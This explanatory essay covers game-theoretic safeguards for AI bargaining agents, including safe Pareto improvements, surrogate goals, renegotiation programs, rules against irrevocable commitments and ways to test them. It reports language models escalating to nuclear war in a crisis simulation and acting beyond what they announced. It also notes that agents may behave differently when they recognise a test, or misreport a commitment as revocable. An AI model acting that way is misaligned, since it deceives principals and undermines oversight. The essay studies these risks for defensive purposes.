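In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, both commissions will raise an army, since a country with an army can invade one without. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to act as if both demanding the desert unarmed were as bad as war.

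| Choices | By default | What the commissions are told the new result is worth | What the new result is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be conditional, so that each country disarms only if the other has given matching instructions. If only Bobbesia disarmed, Aliceland could send its army and get 5 while Bobbesia got −5.

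Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that proving a representative is following altered goals requires a lot of insight into how the representative makes decisions, which seems unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds. They propose commitments that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. The parties first commit to what each combination of choices will lead to, then play a "token game" in which they only write down their choices.

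*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the parties. In one example, a version of Chicken, B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for B. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, so the players can agree that B will concede and that they will share the 8.

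| Written choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for example, B concedes and A pays B 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. The agreement improves every row without giving either player more reason to dare. With or without it, a player gains by daring only if the other's chance of daring is below one in six.

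### Surrogate goals

A single agent could adopt a surrogate goal, something it didn't originally care about but now treats as important, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares this to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers away from the real target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017.

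Suppose an agent runs a database worth $100,000 to its principal, and a criminal who could destroy it at a cost of $20,000 demands a ransom. The agent creates a worthless file and from then on values the file as much as the database. The criminal could delete the file for $18,000, so threatening the file works just as well and would cost less to carry out. If the two sides misjudge each other and the criminal carries out the threat, the principal loses only the worthless file.

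The agent has to be as willing to pay for the file as for the database, or the criminal would go back to threatening the database. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the agent doesn't need to change its values in general, as long as it responds to both threats the same way. If the criminal doubts this, the agent can make the file even easier to attack, to compensate for the risk that the threat won't work.

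However, the criminal's threat is stronger when its target is cheaper to destroy. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this effect using the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out the threat would cost the victim T and the criminal C, and everyone believes the threat, the ransom is (T − C)/2. The file therefore raises the ransom from $40,000 to $41,000. The extra $1,000 is worth paying if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the criminal would otherwise have destroyed the database.

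Deciding how attractive to make the decoy is difficult in practice. Baumann observes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each target is to the threatener. If the decoy isn't attractive enough, the threatener will ignore it, and if it is too attractive, the agent will give up more than it needs to.

### Renegotiation programs

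Two agents that can read each other's programs could also agree on a fallback. A renegotiation program makes the same demand as the agent would have made anyway, and looks for something better only if the demands clash:

```
make my usual demand
if the demands are compatible:
    carry out the deal
else if the other program also renegotiates
        and proposes the same fallback:
    carry out the fallback
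else:
    do what I would have done without a fallback
```

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over which values to give a powerful successor. A demands a 50 per cent share for its own values. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130 per cent, so without a fallback B triggers the device. If both agents' programs propose a fallback in which each tries to take over without using doomsday devices, the agents still fight but avoid the worst outcome. A gentler fallback would be to simulate the war and honour the result. The Center mentions a historical precedent in single combat, where two champions fought in place of their armies.

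A fallback can help everyone, yet an agent may have no reason to choose one. It might worry, for example, that others will bargain harder once they know it has a fallback. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) worked out when each party would choose to renegotiate. They allow for agents that are mistaken about each other, which is how incompatible demands arise. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, they don't meet and both get nothing. With a fallback, they meet in the third slot.

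They prove that an agent expects to do at least as well by adding a renegotiation step to the program it would otherwise have used. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, the outcome doesn't change. If the fallbacks match, the outcome is no worse for either side and may be better. This assumes the agent is certain that others won't punish it just for being willing to renegotiate. The agent also has to choose renegotiation when it expects to do equally well without it.

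The agents may still propose different fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each agent offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and the agents choose from the outcomes both accept. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one party without harming another. Under similar assumptions, the agents have reason to include enough outcomes that each is sure to get at least the lowest payoff it would receive from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this guarantees each side a payoff of at least 1.

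In the pie model, the guarantee is only zero, because giving the whole pie to the other side is also efficient. This guarantee would save each agent from losing 50 in a conflict, but the pie might still go to waste. The guarantee is deliberately low because an agent that gets no more from the fallback than from complete surrender has no reason to start a conflict just to reach it.

The proof also assumes that agents know each other's payoffs, commit without having seen each other's choices, and can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different program. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged a flaw in the published method, which offers the fallback even to agents that bargain harder because of it, so these agents have little to lose. The Center expects that offering the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder because of it would fix the problem,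 but hasn't confirmed this formally.

### Does a safety net encourage higher demands?

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and agents with a fallback might do the same. In the pie model, suppose a conflict with a fallback has a payoff of zero instead of a loss of 50, and agents can still lock in demands for 80.

| | Chance that each locks | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each |
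|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 30% | 9% | 41 |
| Fallback, and agents behave as before | 30% | 9% | 45.5 |
| Fallback, and agents take it into account | 60% | 36% | 32 |

The fallback makes every clash less harmful, but if agents respond by making aggressive demands more often, both end up worse off than without it. A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for a given set of original strategies, and agents who expect one may start with different strategies.

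The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying two conditions that might prevent this. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side accepts the fallback. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not accept the fallback. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not the other side accepts, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the other side would not. It would satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

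Researchers haven't settled which condition agents would insist on. The bolder agents in the table satisfy participation independence if they choose their demands before learning whether the other side has accepted the fallback, but they still do worse. This is a reason to want foreknowledge independence as well, though it would probably be harder to arrange, because a developer would have to stop its plans for a future fallback from influencing the demands its agents make now.

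### Timing and choosing a fallback

The order of commitments may matter for the same reason. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has a reason to be cautious, because it has something to lose when others threaten that goal. If it sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb any threats, it can be reckless with little risk to itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may have to come first.

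Sauerberg and Oesterheld needed a similar rule when they devised a way for players to sell the benefits of avoiding a conflict. Suppose two drivers' payoffs in Chicken total −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The drivers write down their choices, but agree always to act in a way that produces a total of 6. They then transfer money so that each ends up with what the written choices would have earned, and give anything left over to an investor. The investor gets 24 if both wrote "dare" and nothing otherwise. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the investor's share averages two-thirds of a unit, so the drivers can sell that share in advance and split the price. The drivers could raise the price by binding themselves to dare before the sale, so the scheme forbids any other commitments until the sale is over.

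It is less clear what happens when one side commits before the other. If the side that commits second has less reason to accept a fallback, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to agree on one. The Center reports that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't seem to require simultaneous commitments, but the work is unpublished and needs more checking.

Agents can also disagree about which improvement to use. Suppose A would win a war over some territory 70 per cent of the time. A might propose a lottery instead, with a 70 per cent chance of A getting the territory, while B insists on equal chances. Both might prefer either lottery to war, but if their proposals don't match, they fight. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different kinds of safe Pareto improvement on hundreds of thousands of random games, payments made improvements to token games much more common and larger.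 Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because the players could use them to shift the gains from one to the other.

### When a ban would get in the way

Nearly all these protections require agents to bind themselves. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia agree to settle their dispute unarmed, under a rule that lets each country cancel its commitments at any time. Aliceland could wait for Bobbesia to disarm, then cancel and send its army. Bobbesia would expect this and keep its army, so a rule meant to prevent disastrous commitments would bring back the risk of war. Requiring both countries' consent to cancel would avoid this. A ban on self-modification could also stop an agent from adopting a surrogate goal, as in the case of the AI whose overseers died before they could approve one.

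The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, unless they or the people in charge of them make hasty commitments that rule them out. Restricting hasty commitments would help prevent this, but too broad a restriction could also rule out safe Pareto improvements. For example, a developer might ban all binding commitments until researchers understand them better, intending to allow surrogate goals later. If its agents had already settled into a way of bargaining by then, surrogate goals might no longer work.

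## Writing, testing and enforcing a limit

A workable rule requiring agents to keep commitments revocable has to specify who may cancel, for how long and at what cost. The requirement alone doesn't tell an agent whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, or what to do if a supplier insists on a one-year contract. The rule also needs a minimum stake, so that agents don't ask people about small purchases such as lunch orders, and exceptions for commitments that are worth making firm.

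### An illustrative rule

The rule below is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

| Setting | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who may cancel | The agent's principal, without the agent's help |
| For how long | At least 48 hours after the agent tells the principal about the commitment |
| At what cost | No more than 10 per cent of the commitment's value |
| Above what stakes | The rule applies if the commitment could cost anyone more than $1,000 |
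| Exceptions | The principal may approve a firmer commitment if the other party can release the principal from it |

The exception relies on Schelling's distinction between promises, which the other party can waive, and threats, which it can't. A principal could therefore approve a firm promise but not an equally firm threat. The exception allows the agreement in which Aliceland and Bobbesia settle their dispute unarmed, since each country can release the other from it.

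Applying the rule to five commitments shows some of its faults.

| Commitment | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable plane ticket for $1,400 | Needs approval | The rule delays a harmless purchase |
| One-year supply contract at $2,000 a month | Allowed with a 48-hour exit, otherwise needs approval | The exit closes long before the principal is likely to need it |
| $3,000 in an immutable escrow to support a minimum price | Forbidden | The agent can split the deposit |
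| Automatic retaliation that the principal can switch off for 48 hours | Allowed | The threat is irrevocable from the third day |
| Note telling the agent's later self never to accept less than $9,000 | Allowed if the agent reports it | The principal may not realise what the note will cost |

The rule is too strict about the ticket. An agent that finds a good fare at night may lose it while its principal sleeps, although the purchase puts no pressure on anyone and the principal can still decide not to fly. Raising the threshold to $2,000 would allow the purchase, but it would also allow any threat of that size. A better rule would let the principal approve a type of commitment in advance, such as any flight under $2,000 for a particular trip.

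A suitable cancellation period is hard to find for the supply contract. The contract is worth $24,000, so the principal could leave within 48 hours for at most $2,400. The supplier can allow for this by waiting two days before ordering materials, but the exit won't help a principal whose business fails in the sixth month. If the exit stayed open all year, a supplier that had spent $6,000 on equipment for this customer could lose $3,600 of it. The supplier would probably refuse or charge more. The principal may do better to approve a firm contract, which the supplier can still agree to end.

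In the database licence example, the exception lets the buyer approve its $9,000 escrow deposit because the seller can return the money after receiving it. The rule forbids the seller's $3,000 deposit, even if the seller's principal wants it, because the buyer can't release the seller from losing that money in a low-priced sale.

But the seller's agent could make four deposits of $750 instead. Each is below the threshold, and together they bind the agent just as firmly, because one low sale would forfeit them all. The rule could count everything an agent commits in a month, but it would then also catch thirty non-refundable $50 lunches and add to approval fatigue. It would be better to add up what a single event could cost. That would group the four deposits but not the lunches, because it is hard to imagine one event that would waste all thirty.

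Small commitments can also add up across principals. If 10,000 people use copies of the same shopping assistant, and each copy locks up $500 to support the same demand, the copies together lock up $5 million without anyone having to approve it. Perhaps only the company that supplies the assistant could see the total.

The rule is too lenient about automatic retaliation. Suppose a software supplier's agent sets up a program that will erase a customer's data if the customer misses a payment. The supplier has two days to cancel the program, which satisfies the rule, but after that nobody can stop it. A threat should stay revocable until it has been fully carried out, and there should be a delay between the missed payment and the deletion so that someone has time to intervene. Even then, the customer may give in for fear that nobody will. Keeping threats revocable makes them less dangerous, but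 preventing them would require a separate rule.

The note about the minimum price is easy to delete once the principal knows about it, but it is hard to judge what the note could cost. If the best offer is $8,000, the principal loses a $2,000 profit because of the note, and the agent can't know that when it writes it. If agents had to report every note, the important ones would be hard to find. It might be enough for them to report the limits they set for themselves, and not those the principal gave them.

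### Putting the rule into the model

A developer can train its models to follow such a rule and publish the rule so that others know what to expect. The nearest existing example is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. The October version required an agent and its user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", meaning what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Every scope had to include a time after which the agent would stop. The Spec also prohibited agents from creating subagents or modifying themselves without explicit authorisation, and required any subagents to obey the same scope, including orders to stop. This came close to the proposed ban on lock-in, although it was part of a more general rule about risky activities.

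In one of the Spec's examples, an assistant asks a user to confirm a $4,000 budget for a business trip to London. A budget limits how much an agent spends, but not how firmly the agent binds the user. An agent with $4,000 to spend on selling a licence could stay within its budget and still put $3,000 in an immutable escrow contract, which would keep running after the agent's time ran out.

The 2025 Spec also told agents to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. When a user asks for help with a crowded inbox, for example, the assistant should offer to archive old emails instead of deleting them. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this guidance as a set of considerations to balance against others, such as finishing the task quickly. That guidance would discourage the escrow deposit but not clearly forbid it.

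OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can now override the principle on side effects with an explicit instruction, which they couldn't do before. This may make little practical difference, because users already had a large say in what an agent was allowed to do. In the new version, OpenAI also tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which seems to rule out using a locked subagent to avoid a limit on commitments. In another new section, OpenAI tells the model to support human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

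Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI says that training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and that it can't cover every situation. It adds that a model may do the right thing in training for an unintended reason, and then behave differently in a new situation. This is likely to happen in high-stakes bargaining, because a model may seldom encounter it in training.

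A developer's rule also applies only to its own models, so OpenAI's rules don't govern another company's open-weight model. Open-weight models have published weights, so anyone can download one and run it on their own machines. Even if the other company trained the same limit into its model, users could retrain their copies to ignore it and remove any approval step from the surrounding software. The company couldn't switch off or correct those copies. Some users would have a reason to make these changes, since an agent that can lock in a demand often gets better terms from one that can't.

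### Controls outside the model

Chan and colleagues distinguish between changing agents and building systems around them. They compare the first to driving lessons and the second to traffic lights and roundabouts, which affect everyone on the road. External controls can still work when an agent's training fails, and some also apply to agents built on open-weight models.

The principal can start by controlling the agent's access to money. A wallet that needs a second signature for transfers over $1,000 would stop the $3,000 deposit whatever model the agent used. A limit on the total sent to any one contract would also catch four deposits of $750, unless the agent spread them over four contracts. A list of approved contracts would be stricter, and someone could check whether money can be withdrawn from each contract before adding it.

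However, a wallet can only control payments, so it can't stop an agent from accepting a one-year contract by email or writing itself a note. The principal could let the agent draft emails but not send them, though the principal would then have to read each one. The principal also decides how the wallet works, so these controls don't stop a principal who wants the agent to make threats.

Rollbacks can undo mistakes that permissions fail to prevent. Chan and colleagues imagine a company run largely by agents, where a rollback could reverse a mistaken change to someone's pay. They consider rollbacks most useful against misuse and misaligned agents, and commitment devices most useful against failures of cooperation. They treat the conditions for undoing a decision as a separate question. In a negotiation, however, it matters a lot whether one side can reverse a deal alone or needs the other's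 consent, as with exits from smart contracts.

A rollback can also reverse only what the system providing it controls. A bank may be able to return a payment, but it can't retrieve money from an immutable contract on a blockchain or undo the disclosure of a trade secret to a rival. Concessions are also hard to undo. If a customer has accepted a higher price because of a threat and has already signed contracts with its own buyers, cancelling the threat won't restore the customer's old position.

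Parties can enforce a limit by refusing to deal with agents that don't follow it, but they need a reliable way to recognise such agents. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates, revocable by the issuer, that contain checkable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. Other agents could then avoid any agent without a certificate, much as web browsers warn users about insecure sites. An open-weight agent could still ignore the limit, but fewer parties would deal with it.

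Refusal works best for trades, which need both sides' consent. The target of a threat can't make it go away by declining to take part. Certificates would also have to cover commitments an agent makes elsewhere, because a buyer who checks only the seller's software won't find a deposit on another blockchain. Other parties also may not want agents to be able to back out of every commitment. A supplier, for example, would normally prefer a customer that can't cancel, and so would have little reason to enforce that part of the rule.

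Laws can apply to people whom none of these controls would stop. A government could make a business liable for harm caused by its agents' irrevocable commitments, whichever model it uses, or require particular products to have exits, as Article 36 of the EU Data Act does for some smart contracts. But the government has to be able to find whoever is liable. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, as number plates link cars to their owners. The link needn't be public, as long as authorised people can find it when necessary. They note that many online services can already identify a user's account, but the account may be under a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system.

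Courts also act slowly. A court could order the seller to pay damages months after the agent made its deposit, but the order wouldn't change an immutable contract. The threat of damages mainly affects what businesses allow their agents to do beforehand, and would do little to deter someone who hides abroad or has nothing to lose.

### What tests of current models have found

In its April 2026 plans, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed to test when models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to consider such improvements when relevant. It wants to share the results with safety teams at AI companies and work with them on remedies. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and isn't sure results from current models will apply to later ones. The plans contain no test results, only anecdotal evidence.

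There is more evidence about threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two actual moves took effect at the same time.

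Threats usually failed to make the other side back down. It de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included warnings as well as attacks, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using tactical nuclear weapons. The models never chose the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their moves.

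The models often reasoned about whether others would believe them. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 per cent of Claude's games, 71 per cent of Gemini's and 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's. On average, their actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time when stakes were low, but in the middle range 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adapt, although the record of its earlier moves was available to them.

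Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. This is weak evidence because it comes from one game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Deadlines had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight that had a deadline. The highest escalation level it reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a developer that tested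 a limit on commitments only in unhurried negotiations might not discover that its model would break the limit under time pressure.

The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one. Both times GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. The other side couldn't tell that it was an accident. A delay before each action took effect, with a chance to cancel it, might have prevented both wars.

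These results don't show whether AI agents would race to bind themselves. The models could announce what they would do but couldn't bind themselves to do it. Binding threats might have deterred opponents that ignored ordinary ones, or they might have led to more wars. The game also encouraged aggression by presenting an opportunity in some scenarios as one that might not come again, and by giving one side a leader who liked taking risks. Payne didn't run the games with human players, but cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

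There appears to be no published test of whether a current model would make an irrevocable commitment when it could wait, or whether it would obey a rule like the one above. The learning agents in the earlier experiments could make commitments only with everyone's consent. OpenAI has released a set of tests for its Model Spec, but they use a small number of examples to cover as much of the document as possible. A good score on side effects wouldn't show what a model would do when it could gain by binding itself irrevocably.

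Researchers could test this with the earlier game of dividing a pie of 100, in which an agent can lock in a demand for 80 and loses 50 if both sides lock. The model would have three tools, which let it wait, lock in its demand, or lock it in with an exit for its principal. Telling the model how likely the other side is to lock would show whether its choices reflect the risk, since locking is better on average only when that chance is below 30 per cent. Researchers could then withhold the figure but let the model investigate, to see whether it does so before committing. Adding a deadline would show whether it still investigates when time is short.

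### Testing whether an exit works

An agent may describe a commitment as revocable when it isn't. A smart contract might have a cancel function that needs a key nobody has any more, or the agent might have posted a bond elsewhere that makes cancelling ruinously expensive. The surest way to check whether a commitment is revocable is to try to cancel it.

Suppose the licence agent reports that its minimum price of $9,000 is revocable. A tester acting for the principal cancels it without the agent's help, using only the passwords and keys the principal holds. The tester records how long this takes and compares the principal's accounts before and after to find any penalties or other losses. Another tester then poses as a buyer and offers $8,000, which the principal would gladly accept. If the agent refuses, part of the commitment may remain in a second copy of the note, or in a subagent that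 wasn't notified of the cancellation. But the agent might have another reason to refuse, so the testers should make the same offer to an identical agent that never set a minimum. If the original agent accepts, the testers should check the accounts again, because the sale may have triggered a forfeit from a deposit the testers didn't know about.

Test conditions should be realistic and sometimes harsh. A cancellation that works under easy conditions may fail in the last minute of the permitted period or when the agent is offline. An agent might also cooperate only because it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a simulation. But testers can't assume that a model will comply. They could reduce the problem by occasionally cancelling small, real commitments without warning.

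One successful test is weak evidence that cancellation works reliably. If cancellation fails one time in twenty, there is still about a 60 per cent chance that ten attempts in a row will all succeed. Testers need 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the real situation. Testers could easily run 299 trials on a shopping agent, but a failure rate of 1 per cent would be far too high for a system that controls weapons.

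When a system retaliates automatically, testers also have to set off its trigger, because an off switch that works beforehand may fail once the system has begun to respond. They can do this safely only on a copy, and they then have to show that the copy matches the system in use.
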